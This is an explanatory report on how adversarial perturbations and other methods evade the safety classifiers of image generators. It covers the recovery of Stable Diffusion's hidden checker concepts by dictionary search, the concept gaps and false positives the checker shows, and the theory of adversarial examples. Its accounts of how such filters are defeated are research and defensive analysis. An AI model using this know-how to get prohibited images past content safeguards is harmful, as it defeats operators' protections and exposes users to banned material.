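# Adversarial perturbations against the safety classifiers of image generators

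## How image generators check their own output

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies run their generators as hosted services, while other developers publish the model for anyone to download. Many of these models can produce nudity, gore and other material that their operators prohibit, so operators often add a safety checker, a classifier that inspects each generated image and either blocks or delivers it. Classifiers of this sort are known to be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a classifier err. Such a change can reverse the classifier's decision while a person looking at the picture notices little or nothing. This report examines how far safety checkers share this weakness.

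OpenAI says its users generate 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). People can review only a small share of that many images, so software has to make nearly all of the safety decisions.

### One request, from prompt to delivery

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, uses latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing time. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, and earlier diffusion models used much of their computation on it. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained two networks to compress images. An encoder E turns an image x into a latent z = E(x), a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder D turns the latent back into pixels, so that D(z) looks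 almost the same as x.

A separate network learns to remove noise from latents. During training, the developers add random noise ε to the latent of a real picture. The network receives the noisy latent z_t, a number t that indicates the noise level, and the caption y, and outputs a guess ε_θ at the noise. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖².

Generation reverses this process. A user enters a prompt, and a text encoder converts it into embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents images or text. The program starts with a latent of pure random noise. The network uses the prompt's embeddings to estimate the noise in the latent, and the program removes part of that estimate. These two steps repeat many times. The decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The safety checker can inspect the image only after this conversion.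 The user receives the image if the checker accepts it, and otherwise gets a refusal or a blank image.

Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can produce many different pictures, some of which the checker blocks and some of which it accepts. In a hosted service, the provider's computers run every stage from the noise to the check, so the user has no access to the finished picture until after the check.

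Hosted services also combine the output check with other checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that language models first examine the request and can refuse it before generation starts. A monitor then examines any text and pictures going into the generator, and the same monitor examines the result before the user sees it. Not every hosted service uses latent diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built directly into a general-purpose model, but OpenAI has not published the internals in as much detail as Rombach and colleagues did for latent diffusion. A check on the finished picture works the same way with either design because it needs only the pixels, while experiments that alter the latent depend much more on the design.

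### Four kinds of checker

The simplest design compares the picture with a stored list of concepts. It uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photograph of a dog". The checker computes the picture's embedding u and its cosine similarity to each concept's embedding v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is higher when the two point in more similar directions. It blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker uses this design, though its exact rule is more complicated. Q16 is a research classifier for morally objectionable images. Q16's developers used labelled pictures to tune two text embeddings, one for each class, and the program assigns a new picture to the class whose embedding is closer (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*).

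A trained image classifier instead learns the boundary between safe and unsafe images from labelled examples. Some developers train an entire network, while others keep CLIP's image encoder and train only a small network on top of it. Both kinds output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking begins. Commercial classifiers can return more than one number. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. Only six of the thirteen categories accept images, and the document gives accuracy figures only for text.

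Body-region detectors locate specific parts of the body in a picture. A typical detector returns a set of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence score. The threshold applies to each rectangle's score, and a separate rule determines which labels justify a block. NudeNet, a popular open tool, contains both a body-region detector and a classifier for the whole picture. Qu and colleagues tested the classifier, so their results for NudeNet do not apply to the detector.

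The fourth design gives the picture to a multimodal model, one that takes images as well as text, together with a question or a written policy. The model's output is prose, and something has to convert that prose into a decision. In their benchmark of eight classifiers, Qu and colleagues put three versions of the question to each multimodal model, used a small language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and took a majority vote. When a model declined to answer they counted the picture as unsafe. A design like this may have no numerical threshold at all. The wording of the policy does much of the same work, and the effect is large: the overall F1 score of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, was 0.61 with a bare question and 0.68 or 0.71 with versions that spelled out what counts as unsafe. (F1 combines the share of prohibited images caught with the share of blocked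 images that deserved it; 1 is perfect.)

Multimodal checkers cover more kinds of content than the older designs, but they cost more to run. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 per thousand images for GPT-4V. At that price, checking 4 billion images a week would cost $80 million. OpenAI uses a multimodal reasoning model as the output monitor in its current image products, so its own cost per image is presumably far lower. For text, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a cheaper arrangement in which small, fast classifiers select the content that a slower reasoning model then assesses. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. The newer of the four designs therefore do not always replace the older ones.

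### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a prohibited image that it lets through, and a false positive is a permitted image that it blocks. Suppose a checker gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything at or above a threshold. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 images, 100 prohibited and 900 permitted.

| Threshold | Prohibited, blocked | Prohibited, delivered (false negatives) | Permitted, blocked (false positives) | Permitted, delivered |
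|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 27 | 873 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts false negatives from 12 to 4 but raises false positives from 27 to 90. The operator needs a better classifier to reduce both at once.

The trade-off looks worse in ordinary traffic, where prohibited images are probably much rarer than one in ten. If 1,000 of a million pictures are prohibited and the threshold is still at 0.5, the checker catches 880 of them but also blocks 29,970 permitted pictures, so about 97% of its refusals are mistakes. At 4 billion images a week, a false-positive rate of 3% would mean about 120 million wrongly refused pictures a week. This is the main reason an operator cannot counter perturbations simply by setting the threshold very low.

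Checkers differ in how often they miss prohibited images and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones. Qu and colleagues tested two checkers on images collected by searching for terms related to hate. Q16 missed 30.6% of the prohibited images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the rest, whereas GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. Because of the search terms, the harmless images were harder to classify than a random sample, so both false-positive rates would likely be lower on everyday requests.

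OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images generated from deliberately provocative prompts broke the rules. The image-layer check caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%), and the image-layer and prompt-layer checks together caught 658. The 87.3% is hard to interpret because the card gives no false-positive rate for this test, and a checker that blocked every image would score 100%.

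### Perturbations, budgets and access

These false negatives all occur without anyone tampering with the image. An attacker can also cause one deliberately with an adversarial perturbation, a list of numbers δ added to the pixel values of the original image x. The attacker looks for a δ that moves the checker's score for x + δ to the permitted side of the threshold while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change that the experiment allows.

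What a budget of ε allows depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. Under the maximum norm, ε caps the change to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 3, every value in the picture may shift by up to 3. The Euclidean norm caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a few large changes or many tiny ones. Two studies that report the same number under different norms have therefore tested different limits. Random noise can have the same norm as an adversarial perturbation, but only the
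 adversarial perturbation is computed against a classifier.

An attacker can also add the perturbation δ to a latent z, in which case the checker receives the decoded picture D(z + δ). The budget then limits the change to the latent but does not directly limit the change to the pixels. The decoder may turn a modest shift in z into a different face or pose.

What an attacker can compute depends on access, and experiments fall into three levels:

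- **White-box access** means knowledge of the checker's weights, and so of its gradients, which indicate how the score responds to a change in each pixel. Qu and colleagues had this for the open classifiers in their benchmark. They left GPT-4V out of the perturbation tests because OpenAI does not release its gradients, so its absence from those results is no evidence of resistance.
- **Transfer** requires no knowledge of the target's weights. The attacker computes a perturbation on one model and tries it against another, in the hope that the two err alike.
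- **Blocked-or-allowed answers** give the attacker only the checker's decision on each attempt, without a score. Every blocked attempt is also a flagged query, a request that the provider can count against the account. OpenAI's system cards describe such a consequence for biological misuse, where the company reviews conversations after the fact and suspends some accounts that show a pattern.

A result at one level of access does not establish the same result at another. A successful white-box attack shows that a suitable perturbation exists within the budget, but not whether someone who sees only refusals could find it before the provider closes the account.

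People also get prohibited pictures past checkers without using perturbations. A reworded prompt may pass a check on the text, but it leads the generator to produce a different picture, which the output checker still has to judge. Changes of style or layout are closer to perturbations because they alter the image that the checker receives, but they are plainly visible and not limited to a small norm. Qu and colleagues examined these changes separately from perturbations. They took 40 unsafe photographs that three classifiers had correctly identified, made painted and grid versions of each, and discarded the cases in which the content had changed. On the remaining 17 photographs and 153 variants, accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the likely explanation is that the developers had trained those classifiers on real-world images. Broader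 training data is the natural remedy, but it would not necessarily help against a perturbation computed for a particular classifier.

An attack on a safety checker succeeds only if the checker accepts the image and the image still shows what the checker was meant to block. The second condition is easy to neglect, but without it an attacker could succeed every time by blurring a prohibited picture into grey fog. The content almost always survives small changes to the pixels of a finished picture, but it may not survive a perturbed latent, so a person has to look at the result. People don't always agree on how to classify an image, however. When the three annotators of *UnsafeBench* sorted their images into safe, unsafe and unclassifiable, their agreement was 0.47 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect.

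## What the code of the Stable Diffusion checker revealed

Stable Diffusion's built-in checker is much easier to study than the checker of a hosted service, because anyone can download its code and weights and work out exactly how it decides to block a picture. Soon after the model came out, Rando, Paleka and colleagues read the code, recovered the hidden list of concepts that the checker looks for, and tried the checker on small numbers of generated pictures. They computed no adversarial perturbations, but their paper, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), describes the rule that a perturbation against this checker has to defeat.

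The developers added the checker to the code only three days before Stability AI, the company behind the release, published the model for everyone on 22 August 2022. Stability AI had announced a version for researchers on 10 August. The checker's code was also in Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. In September 2022 the checker still had no documentation, and the concepts it blocked appeared only as embeddings, without the corresponding words.

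### The decision rule

The checker passes a finished picture x through CLIP's image encoder, which produces an embedding u of 768 numbers. The developers had already encoded 17 short phrases, one for each concept, with CLIP's text encoder and stored the embeddings, v₁ to v₁₇. For each concept i, the checker computes c_i, the cosine similarity of u and v_i. It blocks the picture if c_i exceeds that concept's threshold t_i for at least one concept, or equivalently, if the largest difference c_i − t_i is above zero.

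Each concept has its own threshold, so a blocked picture can have a lower maximum similarity than one that passes. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40 for two concepts, a picture with similarities of 0.31 and 0.20 is blocked, while one with similarities of 0.29 and 0.39 passes. The checker does not add up near misses, so a picture that falls just short of all 17 thresholds also passes. To get a blocked picture through, an attacker has to lower every similarity that is too high below its threshold without pushing any of the others above theirs.

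If the picture is close to any of three further concepts, which concern depictions of children, the public code of Hugging Face's *safety checker* lowers all 17 thresholds by a fixed amount, making the check stricter.

With this design, the developers did not need to collect prohibited images and train a classifier on them, because CLIP already relates phrases to pictures. They still had to set a similarity threshold for each concept. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a short note by the Hugging Face contributor natolambert for Stable Diffusion's model card (the document that accompanies a published model), describes these thresholds as "hand-engineered". It does not explain how the developers chose them or which pictures they tried. The note also refers to the "class probability" of harmful concepts, but the code computes cosine similarities, which are not probabilities, so a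 similarity of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance that the picture is prohibited.

### Why an embedding is a poor secret

Nobody can read a phrase directly from its embedding. An embedding works somewhat like a password hash, the scrambled string that a website stores in place of the password. Hashing protects only passwords that are hard to guess, because an attacker who has the hash can run a dictionary attack, hashing one guess after another and looking for a match.

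The checker's phrases were easy to guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 one-word guesses and 100 million two-word guesses, whereas a random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The phrases also presumably describe things that an operator would want to block, which narrows the search much further. The text encoder always gives the same embedding for the same phrase, so a cosine similarity of 1 between a guess and a stored vector confirms the guess.

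CLIP embeddings also reveal more than real hashes would. Cryptographers design hash functions so that a nearly correct guess looks no better than a wildly wrong one, but CLIP places phrases with similar meanings near each other. A partly correct guess therefore gets a high similarity score, which shows the searcher where to look next.

Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words and phrases through the text encoder and compared the results with the stored vectors. One pass took about a minute on a graphics processor that costs less than a dollar to rent. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After releasing the paper, they learned that a plain list of the concepts was already online in a repository of LAION, the organisation whose image collection supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed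 that the search had worked, though no page linked to it and nothing in the repository connected it with Stable Diffusion.

The developers could have made the words harder to find by storing vectors that correspond to no phrase, like Q16's tuned embeddings. A dictionary search would then find no exact match, although the nearest words would probably still reveal the subject.

The hidden phrases hardly matter for computing an adversarial perturbation, because the gradients require only the image encoder and the stored vectors. Both come with the download, as do the thresholds. Hiding the phrases therefore did nothing to limit white-box access.

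### Content outside the 17 concepts

All 17 concepts were sexual. None concerned violence or gore, and when Rando and colleagues generated violent pictures, the checker let them through.

Developers who relied on the public descriptions could easily have expected the checker to cover more than it does. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, part of the Diffusers documentation, describes it as a module that estimates whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful". The model card for version 1.5, preserved in a copy as Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, lists depictions of egregious violence and gore among the misuses of the model. It also says that the training data contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without additional safety mechanisms. The only such mechanism it describes is this checker, which has no concept for violence.

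Each violent picture that passes the checker is a false negative by the model card's list of misuses, but it is weak evidence that the checker is easy to deceive, because the checker does not screen for violence. If researchers start an experiment with a mixed collection of prohibited pictures, some will pass without any perturbation, and counting them would inflate the bypass rate. A fair test starts with pictures that the checker blocks before they are perturbed.

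The checker also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to block. For one prompt, pictures in which the explicit content was only part of a larger scene passed about half the time. Rando and colleagues attribute this to the use of one embedding for the whole picture. If most of the picture is harmless, the embedding mostly reflects the harmless part and lies further from the phrases for nudity, even though a person would still call the picture explicit.

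The researchers suggest dividing the picture into segments and checking each one, or retraining CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding, but they tested neither remedy. A body-region detector already examines parts of the picture separately, so this weakness should affect it less. The evasion relied on the prompt and involved no perturbation. The rough figure of 50% comes from one prompt that the researchers chose as an illustration.

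### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

Rando and colleagues found the clearest false positives by chance. They generated 15 images of Donald Trump at a swimming pool from a prompt with nothing explicit in it, using different starting noise for each. The checker blocked 8 of them. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penélope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman", the checker blocked none.

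Fifteen pictures are too few for a reliable rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 15 runs from about 27% to 79%. The researchers also do not state how many pictures they generated for each of the other names. Still, swimwear alone cannot explain the difference, because the other people were in the same scene. All the blocked pictures that the researchers published exceeded the threshold for the same very general concept. CLIP evidently places pictures of this one man near a phrase for explicit material.

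The paper does not establish why. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so a plausible explanation is that its embedding of a famous face reflects the words that often accompanied that face, including words that describe nothing visible. A checker built on CLIP inherits such associations. Rando and colleagues regard this as a fairness problem, since the checker can block pictures of some people far more often than equally harmless pictures of others. CLIP's developers had similarly warned that its biases can depend heavily on which categories a user includes.

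In a second example, the checker matched abstract images to concepts for nudity. The images, shared by the Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä, depicted nothing recognisable, and a human viewer could not see what raised their similarity to those concepts. Adversarial perturbations exploit the same gap between what people see and what the encoder computes, but usually to get a prohibited picture past the checker.

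The 17 phrases show what the developers intended to block, but not which pictures the checker actually blocks. That depends on where CLIP's image encoder places each picture, which nobody can work out from the phrases alone.

### The dispute over secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the researchers who had integrated the model at Hugging Face, they were told that the aim was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Natolambert wrote in a note for the model card that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter."

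Rando and colleagues accept that limiting exposure is a valid aim but think that the harms of secrecy outweigh it. Developers who build a product on Stable Diffusion need to know what the checker covers so that they can add filters for the rest. The hidden information included the fact that the checker did not look for violence. Open documentation would also let outside researchers find and repair weaknesses. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to notice, since an operator could add political concepts to a list that outsiders cannot read. Rando and colleagues cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its components secret.

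The security reason for hiding the phrases looks weak after the dictionary attack. Anyone with modest skills could uncover them in minutes, while a developer who relied on the documentation would not know what the checker blocked. The worry about exposing readers to explicit terms is more reasonable, but it only justifies withholding the terms themselves. One sentence stating that the checker looks for sexual content and ignores violence would have told developers most of what they needed. A user proposed roughly this in the discussion of natolambert's note, asking for "at least broad hints" of what the checker detects besides nudity. Another participant then asked two colleagues whether they could add more information. The surviving copy of the version 1.5 card still contains the original wording.

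Rando and colleagues extend their criticism to closed services, noting that OpenAI had described the filter of its DALL·E generator without listing the exact concepts it blocked. Their argument is harder to apply to such services, because Kerckhoffs had in mind systems that stay secure when everything except a key is public, and an image classifier has no key. Publishing its weights gives every attacker white-box access. Keeping them private gives some protection to a classifier that cannot withstand a white-box attack, though how much depends on whether perturbations computed on other models transfer to it. A provider can avoid this difficulty by keeping the weights private while publishing the categories that the checker covers and how often it errs.

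Some of the paper's other recommendations do not depend on the outcome of this dispute. It recommends that developers maintain a public list of known failures, as the software industry does for security flaws, and name a contact to whom researchers can report problems. It also argues that removing sexual material from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. A generator that has never learned to produce such pictures will produce far fewer for the checker to catch.

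### What inspection cannot show

Reading the code settles how the checker combines its 17 comparisons, but it gives no error rates. Estimating those requires a large set of pictures that people have labelled, and Rando and colleagues say plainly that their examples were not exhaustive. The developers have not supplied the figures either. In a copy from June 2026, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* still has "More information needed" under training data, testing data, metrics and results. (CompVis is the university research group that shared the checker.)

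*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used Q16 and NudeNet to detect inappropriate images automatically, rejecting the built-in checker because of its high false-positive rate. Schramowski had a practical reason to compare the tools, so the judgement is informed, but it cannot replace the measurements on labelled pictures that later laboratory tests provide.

Reading the code reveals even less about how the checker behaves under attack. Reading it confirms that an attacker can compute the gradients, but doesn't show how far a small change to the pixels can move u. That depends on the millions of weights in CLIP's image encoder, and nobody can predict their combined effect by reading them. The picture that passes at 0.29 against a threshold of 0.30 might be easy or hard to push across, and researchers have to compute perturbations and test them to find out.

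### Models that still include the checker

The first generation of Stable Diffusion still comes with the checker. The version 1.4 repository, CompVis's *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, has a folder with the checker's weights, and according to the version 1.5 model card, the model is intended to be used with the checker. The standard program for running these models in Diffusers includes the checker and by default expects it to be present.

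These models are old, but people still download them. A November 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community page* labels version 1.5 "Legacy deprecated" and shows 2.36 million downloads beside it.

Unlike the first generation, Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 do not list the checker in their configuration. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline*, a developer, samulik, asked for help using it and learned that it had to be added by hand. An open generator therefore does not necessarily come with this checker, even if it is called Stable Diffusion.

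People who run an open model on their own computers can turn off the checker, so they do not need a perturbation to get past it. Perturbations matter when someone else runs the checker, such as a website that offers Stable Diffusion to the public and has kept the built-in checker. Even if the site's servers are private, an attacker who guesses that it uses this checker can download an identical copy and study it.

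## Theory: why small changes can reverse a classifier's decision

Suppose a safety checker multiplies each pixel value in a picture by a fixed weight, adds up the products and blocks the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Real checkers are more complex, but simple arithmetic shows why even this one is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### A linear score

A linear classifier computes the score s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a pixel value and wᵢ is its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no pixel value may change by more than e, the score falls furthest when every value with a positive weight goes down by e and every value with a negative weight goes up by e. The terms then all have the same sign, and the score falls by e·Σ|wᵢ|. Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by e independently and with equal probability, so the terms mostly cancel.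 The average change in the score is zero, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is e·√(Σwᵢ²).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, e is 0.01 (about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255), and every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by 0.01 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,505m. A perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by 0.01 × √150,528 × m, or about 3.9m. The aligned shift is about 388 times as large, although both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount.

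Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the aligned shift and noted that it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. They also tested whether training with random noise protects a classifier against adversarial perturbations. A network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits after ordinary training, and 86.2% or 90.4% after training with noise of the same size as the perturbation, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. A safety checker that handles grainy images well may therefore have no resistance to a perturbation computed against it.

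### The gradient as a set of local weights

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For a small enough change, though, the score behaves almost like a linear one:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ

The gradient ∇s(x) contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes. It takes the place of w, but only near x. A different picture has a different gradient, and even for the same picture the approximation gets worse as δ grows.

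For a checker based on CLIP, the calculation has two parts. One is the effect of the pixels on the embedding u, and the other is the effect of u on its cosine similarity c to a stored concept v. The second part has an exact formula. Let û = u/‖u‖ and v̂ = v/‖v‖ be the same vectors scaled to length 1, so that c = u·v̂/‖u‖. The derivative of u·v̂ with respect to u is v̂, and the derivative of ‖u‖ is û. The quotient rule then gives

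∇ᵤc = v̂/‖u‖ − (u·v̂)û/‖u‖² = (v̂ − cû)/‖u‖.

This gradient is perpendicular to u, since û·(v̂ − cû) = c − c = 0. The similarity therefore depends only on the embedding's direction, not its length. The gradient's length is √(1 − c²)/‖u‖, which is largest when c is 0 and falls to 0 as c approaches 1. At a similarity of 0.30, it is still 95% of the maximum. If a checker's thresholds are near 0.30, a small turn at the threshold can therefore change the similarity at nearly the maximum rate.

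A two-dimensional example shows how small the turn can be. Let the concept be v = (1, 0), the picture's embedding u = (0.60, 0.80) and the threshold 0.59. The similarity is 0.60, so the checker blocks the picture. The angle between the vectors is arccos 0.60 ≈ 53.13°, and the similarity drops to the threshold at arccos 0.59 ≈ 53.84°. Turning u away from v by about 0.7°, to roughly (0.59, 0.807), therefore unblocks the picture. In the real checker, the turn also must not trigger a match with any of the other 16 concepts, but 768 dimensions allow many such turns.

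The chain rule connects this to the pixels through ∇ₓc = Jᵀ∇ᵤc, where J is the table of rates at which each pixel value changes each number in the embedding. In a real image encoder, J is the hard part to analyze. If its entries were tiny, even a 0.7-degree change in the embedding would require a visible change to the image. In practice, image classifiers are often very sensitive to small pixel changes, and researchers disagree about why.

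### Is linearity the cause?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked how a network could classify new pictures so well when almost every picture had a misclassified neighbour that looked the same. They conjectured that misclassified inputs are like the rational numbers among the reals, which are too rare for a random test to hit but spread so densely that one is always close by.

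Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed. When they followed a digit along the adversarial direction, they found broad, continuous stretches of misclassified inputs instead of tiny pockets. They attributed the errors to linearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but this lets many small changes add up. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to the success of perturbations that take little computation. A single step based on the gradient's signs changed an ImageNet classifier's decision without moving any pixel value by more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

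Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument about dimension unconvincing. A perturbation changes the classifier's score more in a larger picture, but the score without the perturbation is larger too, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations that fooled 99% of the test digits looked equally strong at both sizes. They also constructed two classes of pictures that a linear classifier separates perfectly with no adversarial examples, because a picture has to visibly turn into a member of the other class to cross the boundary.

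The objection applies to the worked example above. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the possible scores cover a range of 150,528m, so the aligned shift of 1,505m is 1% of the range, and it would be 1% at any resolution. The shift reverses nearly all decisions if most actual pictures score within a few hundred m of the threshold, but few if their scores are spread over the whole range. Linearity explains why an aligned change moves the score so much more than noise does, but not why ordinary pictures should score so close to the threshold.

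Tanay and Griffin argue that small changes can reverse a decision when the classifier's boundary is tilted along a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy, because the training pictures differ so little in that direction. But it brings the boundary close to the data, so a small step in that direction crosses it. They showed this mathematically for linear classifiers, and in their experiments stronger regularisation, which penalises a classifier for fitting the training data too closely, reduced the effect.

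Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of pixel space, and their slope changes where the regions meet. Read strictly, the linear explanation assumes that a picture and its adversarial version lie in roughly the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) refuted this assumption by showing that many regions lie between the two, and that the adversarial direction crosses more of them than a random direction does. Gradients are still useful, because a classifier's score can fall steadily along a path even if its slope changes many times.

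### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each picture. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier picks up useful features whether or not they are robust. Some of these features may be faint patterns that people never notice.

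In the main experiment, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and perturbed each one until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new classifier trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures when the new labels were random. When the labels followed a fixed rule, so that everything visible in a picture pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures.

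Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise in this way. They mention a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that does not rely on such patterns, and an analysis in which Gabriel Goh traced a small part of the accuracy in the random version to robust features that had leaked into the data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether fragile features are useful outside the kind of training that revealed them. They built datasets from robust or fragile features and trained encoders on each by four methods. On CIFAR-10, encoders trained on robust features kept at least 79% of the performance achieved with the original pictures under every method, while those trained on fragile features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues therefore regard fragile features as shortcuts that belong to a particular way of training. They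 also found that the supposedly robust dataset gave little robustness under the other methods, which suggests that the data cannot be the whole cause of the vulnerability.

This finding matters mainly for whether perturbations transfer between models, which depends partly on whether the models learn the same patterns. It is not reassuring about CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions instead of sorting them into labelled classes. A pattern that is useless to other encoders can still change CLIP's embedding.

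### The geometry of many dimensions

A third line of work concerns whether adversarial examples would exist even for a very good classifier. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem with known answers. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

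Gilmer and colleagues proved that this follows from a tiny error rate. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, this bound is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 in 100 and about 0.23 for 1 in 10 million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the bound.

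The bound means that even a small error rate puts errors close to correctly classified points, but the geometry doesn't make errors unavoidable. One of the simpler networks, whose structure suited the spheres, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a different method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same problem from a modest amount of data.

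Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits for pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. A random member of that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U measures how tightly the class concentrates in one part of the space. The prohibited class of a safety checker probably meets the condition, because most possible combinations of pixel values are meaningless static that a checker would presumably let through. If U were moderate, nearly every prohibited picture would have a nearby version that passes. But real pictures are highly structured, and U can be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues say that nobody can know the exact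 value for real images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points to a later theorem in the opposite direction: adversarial examples are not inevitable if the data are localised enough.

The experiments by Shafahi and colleagues also suggest that the number of pixels matters less than the variety of the pictures. Enlarging handwritten digits did not change the theoretical limit as long as the budget grew in proportion. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of values (3,072 against 3,136). Prohibited content comes in many poses, settings and styles, so a checker's task is probably closer to classifying the photographs than the digits.

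### Crowded representations

Recent work links adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other, so changes to several irrelevant ones can add up to a false reading of another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that it complements the older explanations. An experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. It used artificial data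 with features known in advance to be robust or fragile. Training against perturbations made the network drop exactly the fragile features, which left fewer to share its dimensions.

CLIP represents an enormous range of subjects with 768 numbers, so interference could plausibly make checkers built on it vulnerable to small changes, but these studies did not test such a checker. Gorton and Lewis also note that no explanation has won wide acceptance, and several could easily be true together. The best defence depends on which explanations are correct. If fragile patterns are the main cause, an operator can train the checker to ignore them, but will probably lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. If the cause is geometry combined with rare errors, improving accuracy will help, but very slowly.

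### Certified robustness

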